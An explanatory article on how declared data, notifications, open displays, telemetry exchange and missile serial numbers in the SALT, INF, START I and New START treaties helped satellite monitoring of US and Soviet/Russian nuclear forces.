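# Cooperative measures that strengthen satellite monitoring of arms agreements: declared data, serial numbers, open displays and telemetry exchange

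## What can satellites see of a missile force?

Cooperative measures are steps a state takes to make its own weapons easier for another state to check from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, included such measures in the nuclear treaties they signed between 1979 and 2010. They declared how many weapons they had and where, put serial numbers on missiles, gave aircraft visible distinguishing features, brought launchers into the open on request and handed over recordings of missile tests. Both sides did much of their monitoring by satellite, and the measures filled gaps in that coverage, which were larger for some weapons than for others.

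Most of these treaties dealt with strategic weapons, meaning those able to strike one country from the other. They covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which were based in underground silos or, later, on trucks and trains; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and heavy bombers. Many of the missiles carried several warheads, each with its own target (MIRVs).

A state monitors another country's missile force with its "national technical means". The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, says these include photographic satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment, all operated from outside the other country's territory. Both countries would have run this equipment even without a treaty, because it is ordinary intelligence gathering, whereas inspectors can visit only where a treaty allows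 it.

### Cameras, radars and receivers

Thomas Milburn, a psychologist, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral student in political science, described American monitoring equipment for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University. The equipment was secret, so the figures in their *SALT II* (1979) are informed public estimates. They estimated that the best satellite cameras came close to the limit set by the atmosphere, a ground resolution of six inches to one foot from a height of 100 miles. Cloud and turbulence made the resolution worse. Infrared sensors worked at night but produced images about ten times coarser, and satellite radar could penetrate cloud. A satellite first surveyed wide areas at moderate resolution, and analysts then chose places for a closer look from a lower orbit.

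Missile tests required other instruments. Early-warning satellites detected the hot exhaust of a launch. Radars tracked the flight from Turkey, from Shemya Island in the Aleutians and, until the United States lost its stations there, from Iran. Analysts could use the radar data to work out the missile's range and something of its size and shape. Ships near the impact area observed the warheads coming down. Rhyolite satellites intercepted telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test. Measurements of fuel flow, for example, help analysts calculate throw-weight, the useful load a missile can deliver.

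As Milburn and Watman put it, the cameras were good for quantities and the equipment that monitored missile tests was good for qualities. Neither was well suited to establishing some important facts about a missile force.

### What is easy to count and what is not

Missile silos are among the easiest military objects to count from orbit, because building one requires digging a deep hole and lining it with concrete, and the finished silo stays where it is. Under START I (the 1991 *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), a new silo counted against the limits once the builders had poured the concrete or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. This rule is workable only if each side can see the other's excavation.

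Even here, seeing a hole does not establish what it is for. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of a new design at Soviet missile fields. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study by critics of the US government's handling of Soviet compliance, puts the number at about 150. New missile silos would have broken the 1972 agreement, but the Soviets said these were protected launch-control posts. The United States accepted this only in early 1977, more than three years later, according to the State Department's compliance history, which is reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

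Negotiators limited launchers as a proxy for the missiles inside them because launchers were much easier to count. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), set a combined ceiling of 2,400, falling to 2,250, on missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles.

That leaves the missiles that are not in launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a 1980 claim by Representative Robin Beard, a Tennessee Republican and congressional adviser on the arms talks, that Soviet crews had practised reloading 25 to 40 silos of the SS-18, a very large ICBM. This was one politician's account of intelligence, and he was using it to attack the treaty. Whether or not he was right, the number of silos limits how many missiles a country can fire at once but reveals little about how many more it has in storage.

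Mobile launchers are harder still to monitor. START I let a truck-mounted launcher operate in a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. At its base, it shared an area of no more than five square kilometres with up to nine others and could be kept in a garage. Milburn and Watman conceded that photography cannot penetrate buildings, but they thought infrared would reveal much of the activity inside, and that signs of attempted deception would at least give the United States grounds to ask about it. They may be right about activity, but infrared does not help much with a count, because a heated garage can have a warm roof whether or not it holds a launcher.

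A camera also cannot see under a missile's nose cone, where there may be one warhead or ten. Observers have to infer the number from flight tests, by watching how many warheads a missile of that type releases. Bombers pose a similar problem, because the weapons may be inside the aircraft or in a bunker nearby. Under START I, the parties agreed on a number of warheads for each bomber instead of counting what was aboard. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed such a bomber to be equipped for twenty.

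Milburn and Watman had a good argument for why nobody could hide an entirely new weapon. A new missile passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors had a fair chance of detecting every stage after the first. If that chance were only one half at each stage (they thought it much better), a programme would escape notice at all four with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. This calculation treats the stages as independent, so it probably understates the chance of escape, since a state that hides one stage well is likely to hide the next one well too.

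The argument also weakens for weapons that already exist. Milburn and Watman maintained that even old designs need conspicuous production and transport, but these weapons go through fewer stages at which they could be detected. Extra copies of a tested missile need only production and deployment, so on the same assumption they would escape detection 25 percent of the time. Copies that go from the factory into storage would escape detection 50 percent of the time.

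### The treaties

The main agreements that helped outside observers were those from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

| Treaty | In force | Cooperative measures | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
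| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Notices of dismantling | No |
| SALT II | Never | Agreed numbers, visible differences between types, limits on encrypting test data | No |
| INF | 1988–2019 | Declared numbers and sites, notifications, open displays of some mobile ICBMs | Yes, until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Declared numbers and sites, notifications, serial numbers on mobile ICBMs, open displays, test recordings | Yes |
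| New START | 2011–2026 | Declared numbers and sites, notifications, serial numbers, some test recordings | Yes, until 2020 |

President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Both governments said they would still respect it, and the United States kept to that policy until 1986. During those years, the treaty's cooperative provisions rested on political promises.

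### Two rules: do not interfere, do not hide

Everything in the table's third column assumes that the satellites can work. In May 1972 the two governments tried to ensure this by promising not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. The promises are in Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the companion Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles.

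The non-interference rule protects satellites, radars and listening posts from attack or disruption, provided that their owner runs them in line with international law. It does not ban weapons that could be used against them. According to the State Department's history, the Soviet Union could develop an anti-satellite weapon as long as it did not use the weapon against American monitoring satellites. In 1975 some US satellites appeared to have been blinded. American analysts traced the events to large fires along broken gas pipelines, although press reports blamed Soviet lasers.

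The non-concealment rule banned only deliberate concealment that interfered with checking treaty limits, so a state could still hide anything the treaty did not cover. The obligation also did not "require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore continue to do so.

In SALT II the parties kept this language and explained it. They defined deliberate concealment as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which leaves "deliberate" largely unexplained. More usefully, they stated that the rule applied to testing, including attempts to hide which launcher a missile belonged with, and they barred encryption of test data where it impeded verification. After a dispute described below, they also banned shelters over ICBM silos that impede verification, regardless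 of intent.

Article IX of START I has stricter wording, because it drops the word "deliberate" and the clause protecting current practices. It bars the parties from hiding missiles, mobile launchers or the link between them at test ranges. But it applies less widely, because it exempts "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and environmental shelters for strategic arms.

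The exemption covers the most important places because a mobile missile survives an attack by being hard to find. If it had to stay visible at all times, an attacker would know where to aim. By 1991 the parties also had other ways to see what was under the cover, including inspections and open displays on request. The 1972 negotiators had neither, so they had to rely much more on the non-concealment rule.

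### The shelters over the Minuteman silos

The two sides needed a place to argue about such wording in the 1972 agreements, so on 21 December 1972 they set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commissioners took turns presiding, and there was no judge. Their task was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", to work out procedures for dismantling weapons, and to exchange any information either side volunteered.

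The proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979 that this had allowed fairly candid exchanges. He acknowledged that the privacy conflicted with the American preference for openness.

One Soviet complaint concerned the shelters over silos for Minuteman, the main American ICBM. From 1962 to 1972, crews working on the silos used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to protect against the weather. In 1973, as they began to modernise and harden the silos, they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of these stood at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

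At most about one in ninety of the 1,054 American ICBM launchers was under cover at a given moment. But the covered silos were the ones being worked on, which mattered because the parties had agreed in 1972 not to enlarge silos significantly. Soviet satellites could photograph a silo before and after the work, but not while it was covered.

The Soviets argued that the shelters could amount to deliberate concealment under Article V and should be removed. The Americans answered that the shelters were for protection from the weather. The text of the article could support either side. The United States had used shelters since 1962, which made them a current practice in 1972, and it had no evident wish to hide anything. But the new shelters were nearly four times the size of the largest earlier type.

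Nobody ruled on the question. In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that they agreed neither should cover silos with shelters that impede verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The Americans replied that they had complied all along and would do nothing further.

The Soviets raised the shelters again in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations. SALT II would count launchers for Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, differently from launchers for Minuteman III, which carried several. The Soviets said they had trouble telling the launchers apart and that the shelters made it harder. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and a ban on them went into the treaty text.

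In early 1977 American satellites photographed a large net over a silo being converted at a Soviet test range. The United States objected that such a covering could hide changes in the silo's dimensions, an objection similar to the one the Soviets were making about Minuteman. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied, but later took the net down.

In both cases a government gave up the practice without conceding the legal point. The Commission seems to have been useful because it gave each side a private place to complain and a way to back down. In the dispute over the Minuteman shelters, it produced only a partial remedy until treaty negotiations supplied the rest. This account calls for some caution because the State Department published it in July 1979, when the administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II and had good reason to present past disputes as settled.

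The Heritage Foundation study was much more pessimistic about the process. Its best example is the SS-19, a Soviet missile with a volume of about 100 cubic metres that replaced one of 69 cubic metres. The United States had announced in 1972 that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as "heavy", and the agreement barred the conversion of light launchers into heavy ones. But the Soviets had never accepted that definition, and their silos stayed within the permitted dimensions. American intelligence had no trouble observing the missile, but there was no violation to report, and better satellites would not have changed that.

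The Commission lost much of its standing under President Reagan. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the administration played it down between 1981 and 1985 while accusations of Soviet cheating multiplied in the press. It kept meeting, and *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains American preparations for a session due to open that October. Later treaties had their own commissions: the Special Verification Commission for INF, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for START I and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START.

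### Three jobs for a cooperative measure

A ban on hiding weapons requires a state to leave them as visible as they would normally be. A cooperative measure requires the state to do more, and what it can add depends on why the weapons are difficult to observe by satellite.

Missile forces can be hard to find by satellite. The Soviet Union was enormous, and a close-look camera covers little ground, so a declared list of bases, or a notice that a launcher has moved, shows the observer where to look. The satellite can then check whether the declared objects are there. It is much worse at checking that there are no others elsewhere, and a country that cheats would leave the extra ones off the list.

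In other cases the observer can see an object but cannot tell its type, as with the two Minuteman launchers, or knows which building a launcher is in but cannot see through the roof. The owner can help by building in a visible difference between types or by rolling the launcher outside, and the observer can then check by satellite. How much the observer learns depends on whether the visible feature is related to what the weapon can do, and on whether the owner had time to rearrange things before the satellite took the picture.

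Some facts do not appear in any image, such as how much fuel a missile burned in a test or which of two identical missiles is in the canister. Only the owner can supply these, through test recordings or serial numbers. The observer then needs an independent way to detect false information, such as a radar track of the same flight or an inspector who reads the serial number off the missile.

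## How did agreed data bases help satellites?

The simplest fact an owner can supply is how many weapons it has. The United States and the Soviet Union did without a full set of such figures in their first strategic arms agreement, the SALT I Interim Agreement. According to the Heritage Foundation study, it limited fixed ICBM launchers and the ways in which each side could convert them. For land-based missiles, it froze construction, so neither side could begin a new silo after the middle of 1972. To check a freeze, an observer only needs to know whether anyone is digging. A new silo would have broken the agreement whether the Soviet Union started with 1,400 or 1,600, so the Americans could use their own count and the Soviets never had to confirm it.

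SALT II set equal ceilings and required a side above them to dismantle the excess, so each side's starting number now mattered, as did the question of what to count. The parties agreed to leave out 177 old American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were out of service and partly dismantled. Without that agreement, Soviet analysts could have counted 1,231 American launchers where the Americans counted 1,054. The parties also left out the Tu-142, a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 bomber.

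Exchanging figures exposes disagreements over definitions before they lead to accusations. American intelligence could estimate Soviet forces, but its estimate would follow the American reading of the definitions, so the United States had good reason to press the Soviets for their own numbers.

Soviet officials had long treated the size of their forces as secret, and in earlier talks they had let the Americans state the numbers for both sides. Supplying the totals gave away little of military value, since American satellites had been photographing Soviet silos for years. But once the Soviet Union had signed a declaration of 1,398 ICBM launchers, American officials could ask it to explain any photograph that appeared to show more.

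### The figures of June 1979

The heads of the two delegations signed a memorandum in Vienna on 18 June 1979 that gave agreed figures for each side's forces as of 1 November 1978. On the same day, each side also handed over a statement of its current forces.

| Category | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
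| Fixed ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| SLBM launchers for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Three more lines covered ballistic missiles launched from aircraft and the bombers equipped only for them. Both sides entered zero on all three.

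The top two lines are identical, so both sides were in effect declaring that they had no mobile ICBM launchers. Analysts could check the figure of 1,398 Soviet silos by counting them in satellite photographs. They could not confirm the absence of mobile launchers in the same way, because a launcher missing from the photographs could be hidden in a building.

On the third line, the Soviet figure rose by 32 in seven and a half months while the total stayed the same. The Soviets were evidently converting old silos for MIRVed missiles. Under SALT II, a silo changed category when the work first reached a stage that definitely indicated conversion, so the rule depended on work that might be visible from above.

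American missile submarines of the time had sixteen launch tubes each, so 656 launchers meant 41 submarines. These submarines are large and spend part of their time in port. The Soviet figure for MIRVed submarine missiles rose by sixteen, which would fit one more submarine. Because the Soviet total stayed at 950, the Soviets must have converted or removed sixteen older launchers. The bomber figures depended most on definitions, since analysts first had to agree which large aircraft were bombers.

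Each side could also use the totals to estimate how much the other would have to dismantle. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers combined, and the United States had 2,283. To reach the final ceiling of 2,250 by the end of 1981, the Soviets would have had to remove 254 and the Americans 33. Analysts could then look for that many demolished silos, scrapped bombers and cut-up submarine tubes.

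### What lay behind the American 1,054

Soviet analysts could confirm the American figure of 1,054 fairly well by counting silos in satellite images, provided they left out the 177 retired launchers and those used only for tests and training. They could not confirm the figure of 550 this way.

Minuteman III was the only American ICBM with MIRVs, so the 550 were its launchers. Most of the other 504 held the single-warhead Minuteman II. To avoid counting warheads, the negotiators classified missiles and launchers by type. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. If a side had developed and tested a type of launcher for such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too. A Minuteman III with a single warhead would therefore still have counted as MIRVed.

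This left the Soviets with the easier question of which silos were Minuteman III silos, though their complaint about the Minuteman shelters had shown that even this was not very easy to answer. In practice, the total of 1,054 ICBM launchers rested largely on observation, while the figure of 550 MIRVed launchers rested on observed flight tests, the type rule and what the Americans said about which silos held which missile. The Americans had little reason to understate the second figure, because the limit on MIRVed ICBM launchers was 820. They could have added 270 more before reaching it, although a combined limit on land and sea launchers would have stopped them sooner.

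The same rule probably made the Soviet figure larger than the number of launchers that held MIRVed missiles. The Soviets had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with both single and multiple warheads, so all launchers for these missiles counted as MIRVed. At two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some silos held older missiles but looked like those for MIRVed ones. The parties agreed to count every ICBM launcher in both fields as MIRVed, so the silos with older missiles used up part of the Soviet allowance.

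A more serious weakness was that the memorandum gave no locations. If American analysts had found 1,406 Soviet silos, they would have known that this was eight more than declared, but not which silos were the extra ones. The parties were to update the figures when SALT II entered into force, keep them current by category in the Standing Consultative Commission, and report dismantling there at least twice a year. The treaty never entered into force, so none of these duties became binding.

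### From totals to an inventory

In START I, the parties replaced the page of totals with an inventory, initially current to 1 September 1990. They listed their missiles and bombers by type, with the bases and related facilities and the number of each type at each location, according to *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* by David Thomson, a retired Los Alamos physicist (Thomson 1992). The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, a Russian defence of the treaty, adds that they exchanged technical data, site layouts, and photographs of missiles, launchers, transport vehicles, bombers and submarines.

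The technical data helped analysts interpret their own photographs. If satellite cameras were as sharp as public estimates suggested in 1979, an analyst could measure a missile canister about twenty metres long and compare it with the declared length of each type. This works only if both sides measure in the same way. In 1995 the START I commission was still working out how to measure the height of the sheds for Russia's missile trains. The Russians confirmed that the declared height should be measured to the highest point of the structure.

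Locations made a bigger difference. With a figure for each base, a party could trace a discrepancy of eight launchers to a particular base and photograph that base again by satellite. The parties gave coordinates for individual silos and, separately, for silos used as launch control centres. This made a repeat of the 1973 dispute over Soviet control posts less likely, because each party had to declare where its control silos were, and Article V of START I barred it from converting them into launchers.

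The coordinates were normally accurate to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so the coordinates were precise enough to point a camera but might not show which of two neighbouring sites an entry described. If the two sites looked alike, the receiving side could ask how to tell them apart, and the owner had fifteen days to supply a distinguishing feature or more exact coordinates.

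### Keeping the data current

An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone moves a missile, so the parties agreed to the *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty*, which set a timetable for reporting changes. The US State Department later published the protocol with the commission's amendments.

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| Treaty enters into force | Full data within 30 days |
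| End of each six-month period | Updated data within 30 days |
| Change in a declared item | Within 5 days afterwards |
| Digging begins for a new silo | Within 5 days afterwards |
| First treaty item appears at, or leaves, a new facility | At least 30 days beforehand |
| First missile or first stage leaves a new factory | At least 90 days beforehand |

The five-day notice covered any change in the declared data unless another notice had already reported it. It had to include the number and type of the items, their location and the date. For a new facility, the owner also had to send a site diagram through diplomatic channels within another 48 hours.

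Notices of new silos, for example, made satellite photographs more useful. If an American satellite photographed a large hole in a Russian missile field, analysts could look for a matching notice giving the name of the base, the coordinates, the date digging began and the type of missile planned for the silo. A silo without a notice would be a violation even if Russia was well below every limit. Thomson made a similar point about movements, which analysts might see in satellite images but be unable to explain. He described the data and their updates as a continuous baseline against which to compare all other observations.

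Thomson counted 82 types of notice in the notification protocol and another 22 in the protocol on inspections. The Luxembourg Forum article puts the number at 152, in ten groups. The higher figure may include formats that the parties added later or reflect a different way of counting.

The parties sent the notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had set up under a 1987 agreement to provide continuous communication between the two governments. The receiving centre had to acknowledge each message within an hour, so neither side could later deny receiving a message. Acknowledging a message did not mean accepting its contents as true.

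The US Air Force's *Administrative Tools* instructed its units on how to report treaty events. When an event occurred, the unit submitted a numbered form through a computer system called STARS or by fax, and telephoned its command to say that the form was coming. The command reviewed the form, and a central office approved it. That office also removed the serial numbers that the Air Force used to track most weapons internally, because the treaty did not require them.

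The Air Force kept logs of bomber departures and arrivals, but the treaty required notice of a bomber's visit to another declared facility only when it lasted more than 24 hours. A government had to keep more detailed records than it handed over. It also needed a way to fix ordinary mistakes, because either side could have taken a typing error as evidence of a hidden missile. There were separate forms for requesting clarification of a notice and for correcting one.

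### Which data could the public see?

Article VIII of START I let either government publish the data of 1 September 1990 and the accompanying photographs. Neither could publish the coordinates or site diagrams it received unless the other agreed. The two governments had to consult before releasing later updates or other information. Officials who needed the restricted material for their work could still use it.

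The treaty does not explain the distinction. Most likely, each government was willing to share exact positions with the other but not with the public. Outside researchers could therefore compare the published totals with the treaty limits, but they lacked the exact positions that a government analyst could use to check a declaration against a satellite image.

Even the restricted exchange was a big change for the Soviet Union. The Luxembourg Forum article says that recent adversaries had never shared so much highly classified information, and that the United States, Britain and France are not so open with one another. The article was written to defend START I against Russian politicians who had called the treaty "treacherous" or "criminal", which may have influenced its praise of the openness. Still, the shared data had grown from a list of totals in 1979 into a guide to the whole force.

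### One launcher moves to another base

Mobile launchers are hard to track by satellite, so moving one between bases is a good test of the system. If Russia were moving a launcher for the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on a large truck, the data base would already list the number of launchers at each restricted area, the small zone where the trucks normally stay. Garages there hide the launchers, but Article VI of START I did not allow a restricted area to have garage space for more launchers than the owner had declared for it, so an extra garage would have been suspicious even if satellites could not see inside.

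Russia had to report a road-mobile launcher's starting point, destination and departure date at least 24 hours before it left. The launcher then had 25 days to complete the journey. Russia could have no more than 15 percent of its deployed road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, outside their restricted areas for relocation at once.

Within 48 hours of the launcher's arrival, Russia had to send another notice with the dates of departure and arrival and the missile's serial number. If part of the route lay outside the deployment area, the notice also had to include the launcher's position, with the date and time, at least once every four days.

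The Americans received these positions only after the journey was over, so they couldn't use them to attack the launcher on the road, which was presumably the Russians' concern. An analyst could still check whether the launcher was there in any photograph taken at the right time. The next six-monthly update should then list one launcher fewer in the old area and one more in the new area.

Now suppose Russia reported the move but hid the launcher in a forest. If the new area had a declared total of nine launchers, only eight would be there. The Americans might discover this by asking Russia to bring the launchers into the open or by sending inspectors. If Russia instead left the launcher at its old base, that base would have one too many and the new area one too few. Russia could report another move to cover the gap, but that would only create a gap somewhere else.

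The owner also could not get rid of the launcher on paper. Moving a launcher left the national total unchanged, so the owner could lower the total only by recording an elimination, an accident or some other event. To report a launcher lost in an accident, the owner had to give an assumed date and place and the circumstances, if known. Double-entry bookkeeping works in a similar way, since a false figure in one account tends to leave another out of balance.

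A weakness of the method is that the records still balance while the launcher is out of place, so observers find the error only if they look at the right base before the owner puts the launcher back.

Sometimes both sides knew that an entry was inaccurate. In August 2000, Russia's entries listed nine SS-25 launchers in a restricted area at Drovyanaya and nine in another at Yoshkar-Ola. Russia had lacked the money to finish the garages there, so it was keeping the launchers in maintenance buildings at the same bases. The United States accepted this temporarily, but if it asked for a display or an inspection at the maintenance building, Russia had to open any finished or half-built garages in the restricted area at the same time. Otherwise, Russia could have used the two locations to conceal extra launchers.

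### Arguments over maps

The parties also had to agree on the boundary of each declared facility. A site diagram maps the facility and its boundary, and the boundary helps determine where inspectors may go. The US State Department published some of the resulting disputes in a collection of statements from the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The first document in the collection is the *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995).

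One dispute concerned Nenoksa, a Russian submarine-missile test range on the White Sea. In a revised diagram dated 5 December 1994, Russia redrew the boundary to exclude part of the range, and declared that land a separate space launch facility. This might have worried the United States because a rocket that launches satellites can be much the same as a ballistic missile, and the new boundary could put buildings beyond the reach of inspectors at the test range.

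The United States accepted the diagram showing Russia's new boundary on 8 March 2000, more than five years after the diagram's date. In return, American inspectors could enter the removed land once, during their next inspection of the range. On the same day, the commission clarified that a country removing land from a facility in future had to declare that land as a new facility or as part of another existing one, no later than the time of the removal.

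Other disputes were easier to settle. At Bershet', a base for Russian missile trains, the site diagram left out some rail spurs near the entrance. The United States dropped its questions about the spurs in December 1995 on the understanding that Russia would not base, store or maintain declared treaty items on them. Satellites could help check this, since a missile train on an open spur is visible from above. At about the same time, the United States redrew its diagram of the Vandenberg test range in California to include a disputed launcher in the area open to inspection.

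### Places that nobody declared

All these checks start from an entry in the data base, which contains no direct evidence about unlisted places. If a government secretly built twenty launchers and kept them at an unlisted site, every listed base would still have the number of launchers declared for it.

The list still helped indirectly. Analysts who knew where to find the declared force could check it faster and spend more time searching elsewhere. The treaty also restricted where weapons could be, with rules such as keeping deployed silos at declared bases and letting mobile launchers leave their restricted areas only for permitted movements. A single clear photograph of a launcher in the wrong place could therefore be evidence of a violation, even without a count of the whole force. SALT II gave only totals, so the same photograph would not have shown whether the launcher was one of the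 1,398.

But somebody had to find the launcher first, and even inspectors had little freedom to search. START I provided for inspections of "suspect sites" to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles. According to Thomson, inspectors could visit only the sites on an agreed list, three for each side.

Russian inspectors found one undeclared missile, an inert mock-up of a submarine-launched Poseidon that had been on display in the Washington Navy Yard museum since 1980. According to the commission statements, the Americans had accidentally left it off their list and promised to include it in the next update.

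## What did serial numbers on missiles add?

START I required serial numbers on missiles because an observer who only counts missiles can't tell whether two sightings are of one missile or two. Satellites couldn't read the numbers, and many mobile missiles were inside canisters anyway.

Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, gave an example in which inspectors find 30 missiles at site A in January, 40 at site B in June and 50 at site C in December. Suppose the limit is 100. The sightings add up to 120, but missiles may have moved between visits, so the inspectors could have seen anywhere from 50 to 120 different missiles. If they had read a number off each missile and all 120 numbers were different, the owner would have at least 120 missiles, unless it had destroyed or built some during the year, which the records should show.

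Serial numbers let analysts follow individual missiles through the owner's records. The owner reports a missile's number when it leaves the factory, moves to another base or goes for destruction. Satellites may photograph a launcher on the road or cut-up missile stages on the ground, and inspectors read the numbers on some of the missiles. If those numbers match the records, analysts have more reason to trust the records about missiles they see only from orbit.

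### Who applied the number, and where

The U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, which contains the START I rules, defines a "unique identifier" as a non-repeating production number made up of letters and digits. The missile's owner applied it "using its own technology", so the other side did not attach anything to the missile. Soviet negotiators said their identifiers might be part of a longer factory number and that they would mask the rest.

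Where the number went depended on the missile's age and packaging. If a missile was kept in a launch canister and already existed when the parties signed the treaty in July 1991, only the canister needed a number. The Soviets said they were not certain of the numbers on the first stages (the lowest and largest sections) inside, and that opening every canister to check would be too burdensome. A canistered missile that left the factory after signature needed a number on both the canister and the first stage. The owner had to declare which canister went with which stage and could not change either number afterwards. A missile without a canister, such as the American Peacekeeper, had its number on the first stage.

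For older Soviet missiles, the serial number identified only the canister. Inspectors could look at a canister and measure it, but they could not have it opened if the owner declared that it held a missile. For newer missiles, they could compare the canister number with the first-stage number only if the first-stage number was visible from outside, or if crews took the missile out of its canister to destroy it.

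Reading serial numbers was most useful at the factory gate, because a missile's record then began with something the other side had seen for itself. Under START I, each side could station permanent monitors at certain of the other's missile plants. The owner had to give the monitors a new missile's number before the missile passed through the gate, and they could read the number on the canister as it went by. Inspectors could read the number again at declared bases, after exercises in which mobile launchers had dispersed, and at elimination. The escort chose where the inspectors stood, but they had to be able to read the number accurately from there. If the number was out of sight, the owner had to copy it onto a visible surface.

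Only ICBMs for mobile launchers had to carry identifiers, probably because a spare mobile missile needs only a truck. Any other spare missile is of little immediate use without an extra silo or submarine tube, which satellites would probably notice. If a missile of a mobile type was in a silo, its identifier was not read, because nobody could reach it without lifting the missile out.

### New START numbered everything

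New START extended serial numbers to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a canistered missile had one number, which the owner put on the first stage and repeated on the canister. The owner also had to repeat a deployed missile's number at its launcher, because inspectors could not see the first stage of a missile in a silo or submarine.

At bases with deployed weapons, inspectors could read the serial numbers of the missiles they had picked for a warhead count, the bombers they had picked to inspect, and every non-deployed missile on the site. They therefore checked only a sample of the deployed force. At other sites, such as storage depots, they could read the numbers on non-deployed missiles and on the remains of eliminated solid-fuel missiles.

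The wording caused a small practical problem with submarines. An ICBM's number could go on its launcher "or near it", but a submarine missile's number had to go "directly on" the launcher, which is a tube under a hatch. On 21 November 2013 the two sides agreed in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013) that the number could appear on a sign on a stand or a cone next to the hatch. If the crew put a temporary shelter over the tube for the warhead inspection, the number also had to be visible inside the shelter.

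So the sign that an inspector read on the deck was the host's formal statement of which missile was in the tube, not physical evidence of it. The host would have to keep that statement consistent with every other record of the missile.

New START relied on these records more than START I had, because it had no permanent monitors at factory gates, so the other side first learned a missile's number from its owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that the treaty also ended inspections after dispersal exercises, although the parties still tracked mobile missiles by their identifiers. American inspectors had about 35 facilities to cover, compared with around 70 under START I, so they could visit a larger share each year.

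### A ledger of five missiles

An invented example shows what serial numbers can establish. A country has built five mobile missiles and destroyed one, and has declared these records:

| Number | Declared location | Last reported event |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | North base | Arrived from factory, 1993 |
| 102 | North base | Arrived from factory, 1993 |
| 103 | South base | Moved from North base, 1995 |
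| 104 | South base | Arrived from factory, 1994 |
| 105 | None | Destroyed, 1996 |

In 1997, inspectors visit North base and find two missiles, as declared. A count alone would show no problem, but the serial numbers are 101 and 104, and missile 104 should be at South base. The owner has either moved it without notice or made a mistake in the records. Neither would mean that the owner has too many missiles.

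Suppose missile 102 is missing from North base. The inspectors can look for it at South base, and if it is there, the owner has probably swapped two missiles without reporting it. If they can't find it anywhere, the problem is more serious, because the missile could be on a hidden launcher. Even so, the owner may have no more missiles than it declared.

A repeated number is stronger evidence, but the timing matters. If inspectors read 101 at North base in May and at South base in June, the owner may have moved the missile. Analysts would look for a movement notice and satellite photographs of a launcher in transit. If the inspectors see two missiles marked 101 on the same day, at least one of the markings is false. To learn whether there is an extra missile, they must also look for 102, 103 and 104. If they find all three, there are five missiles where the owner declared four. If anyone sees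 105 again, either the owner never destroyed it or another missile carries its number.

Finally, suppose the inspectors find a missile numbered 106, which is not on the list. They know the declaration is false without having seen any of the other missiles. Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, START I inspectors could confirm both that the declared items were present and that there were no others. Fetter and Garwin described the general principle using tags, which are marks attached to each permitted weapon. They wrote that tagging turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged weapons. A ban is easier to check because one sighting can show a violation.

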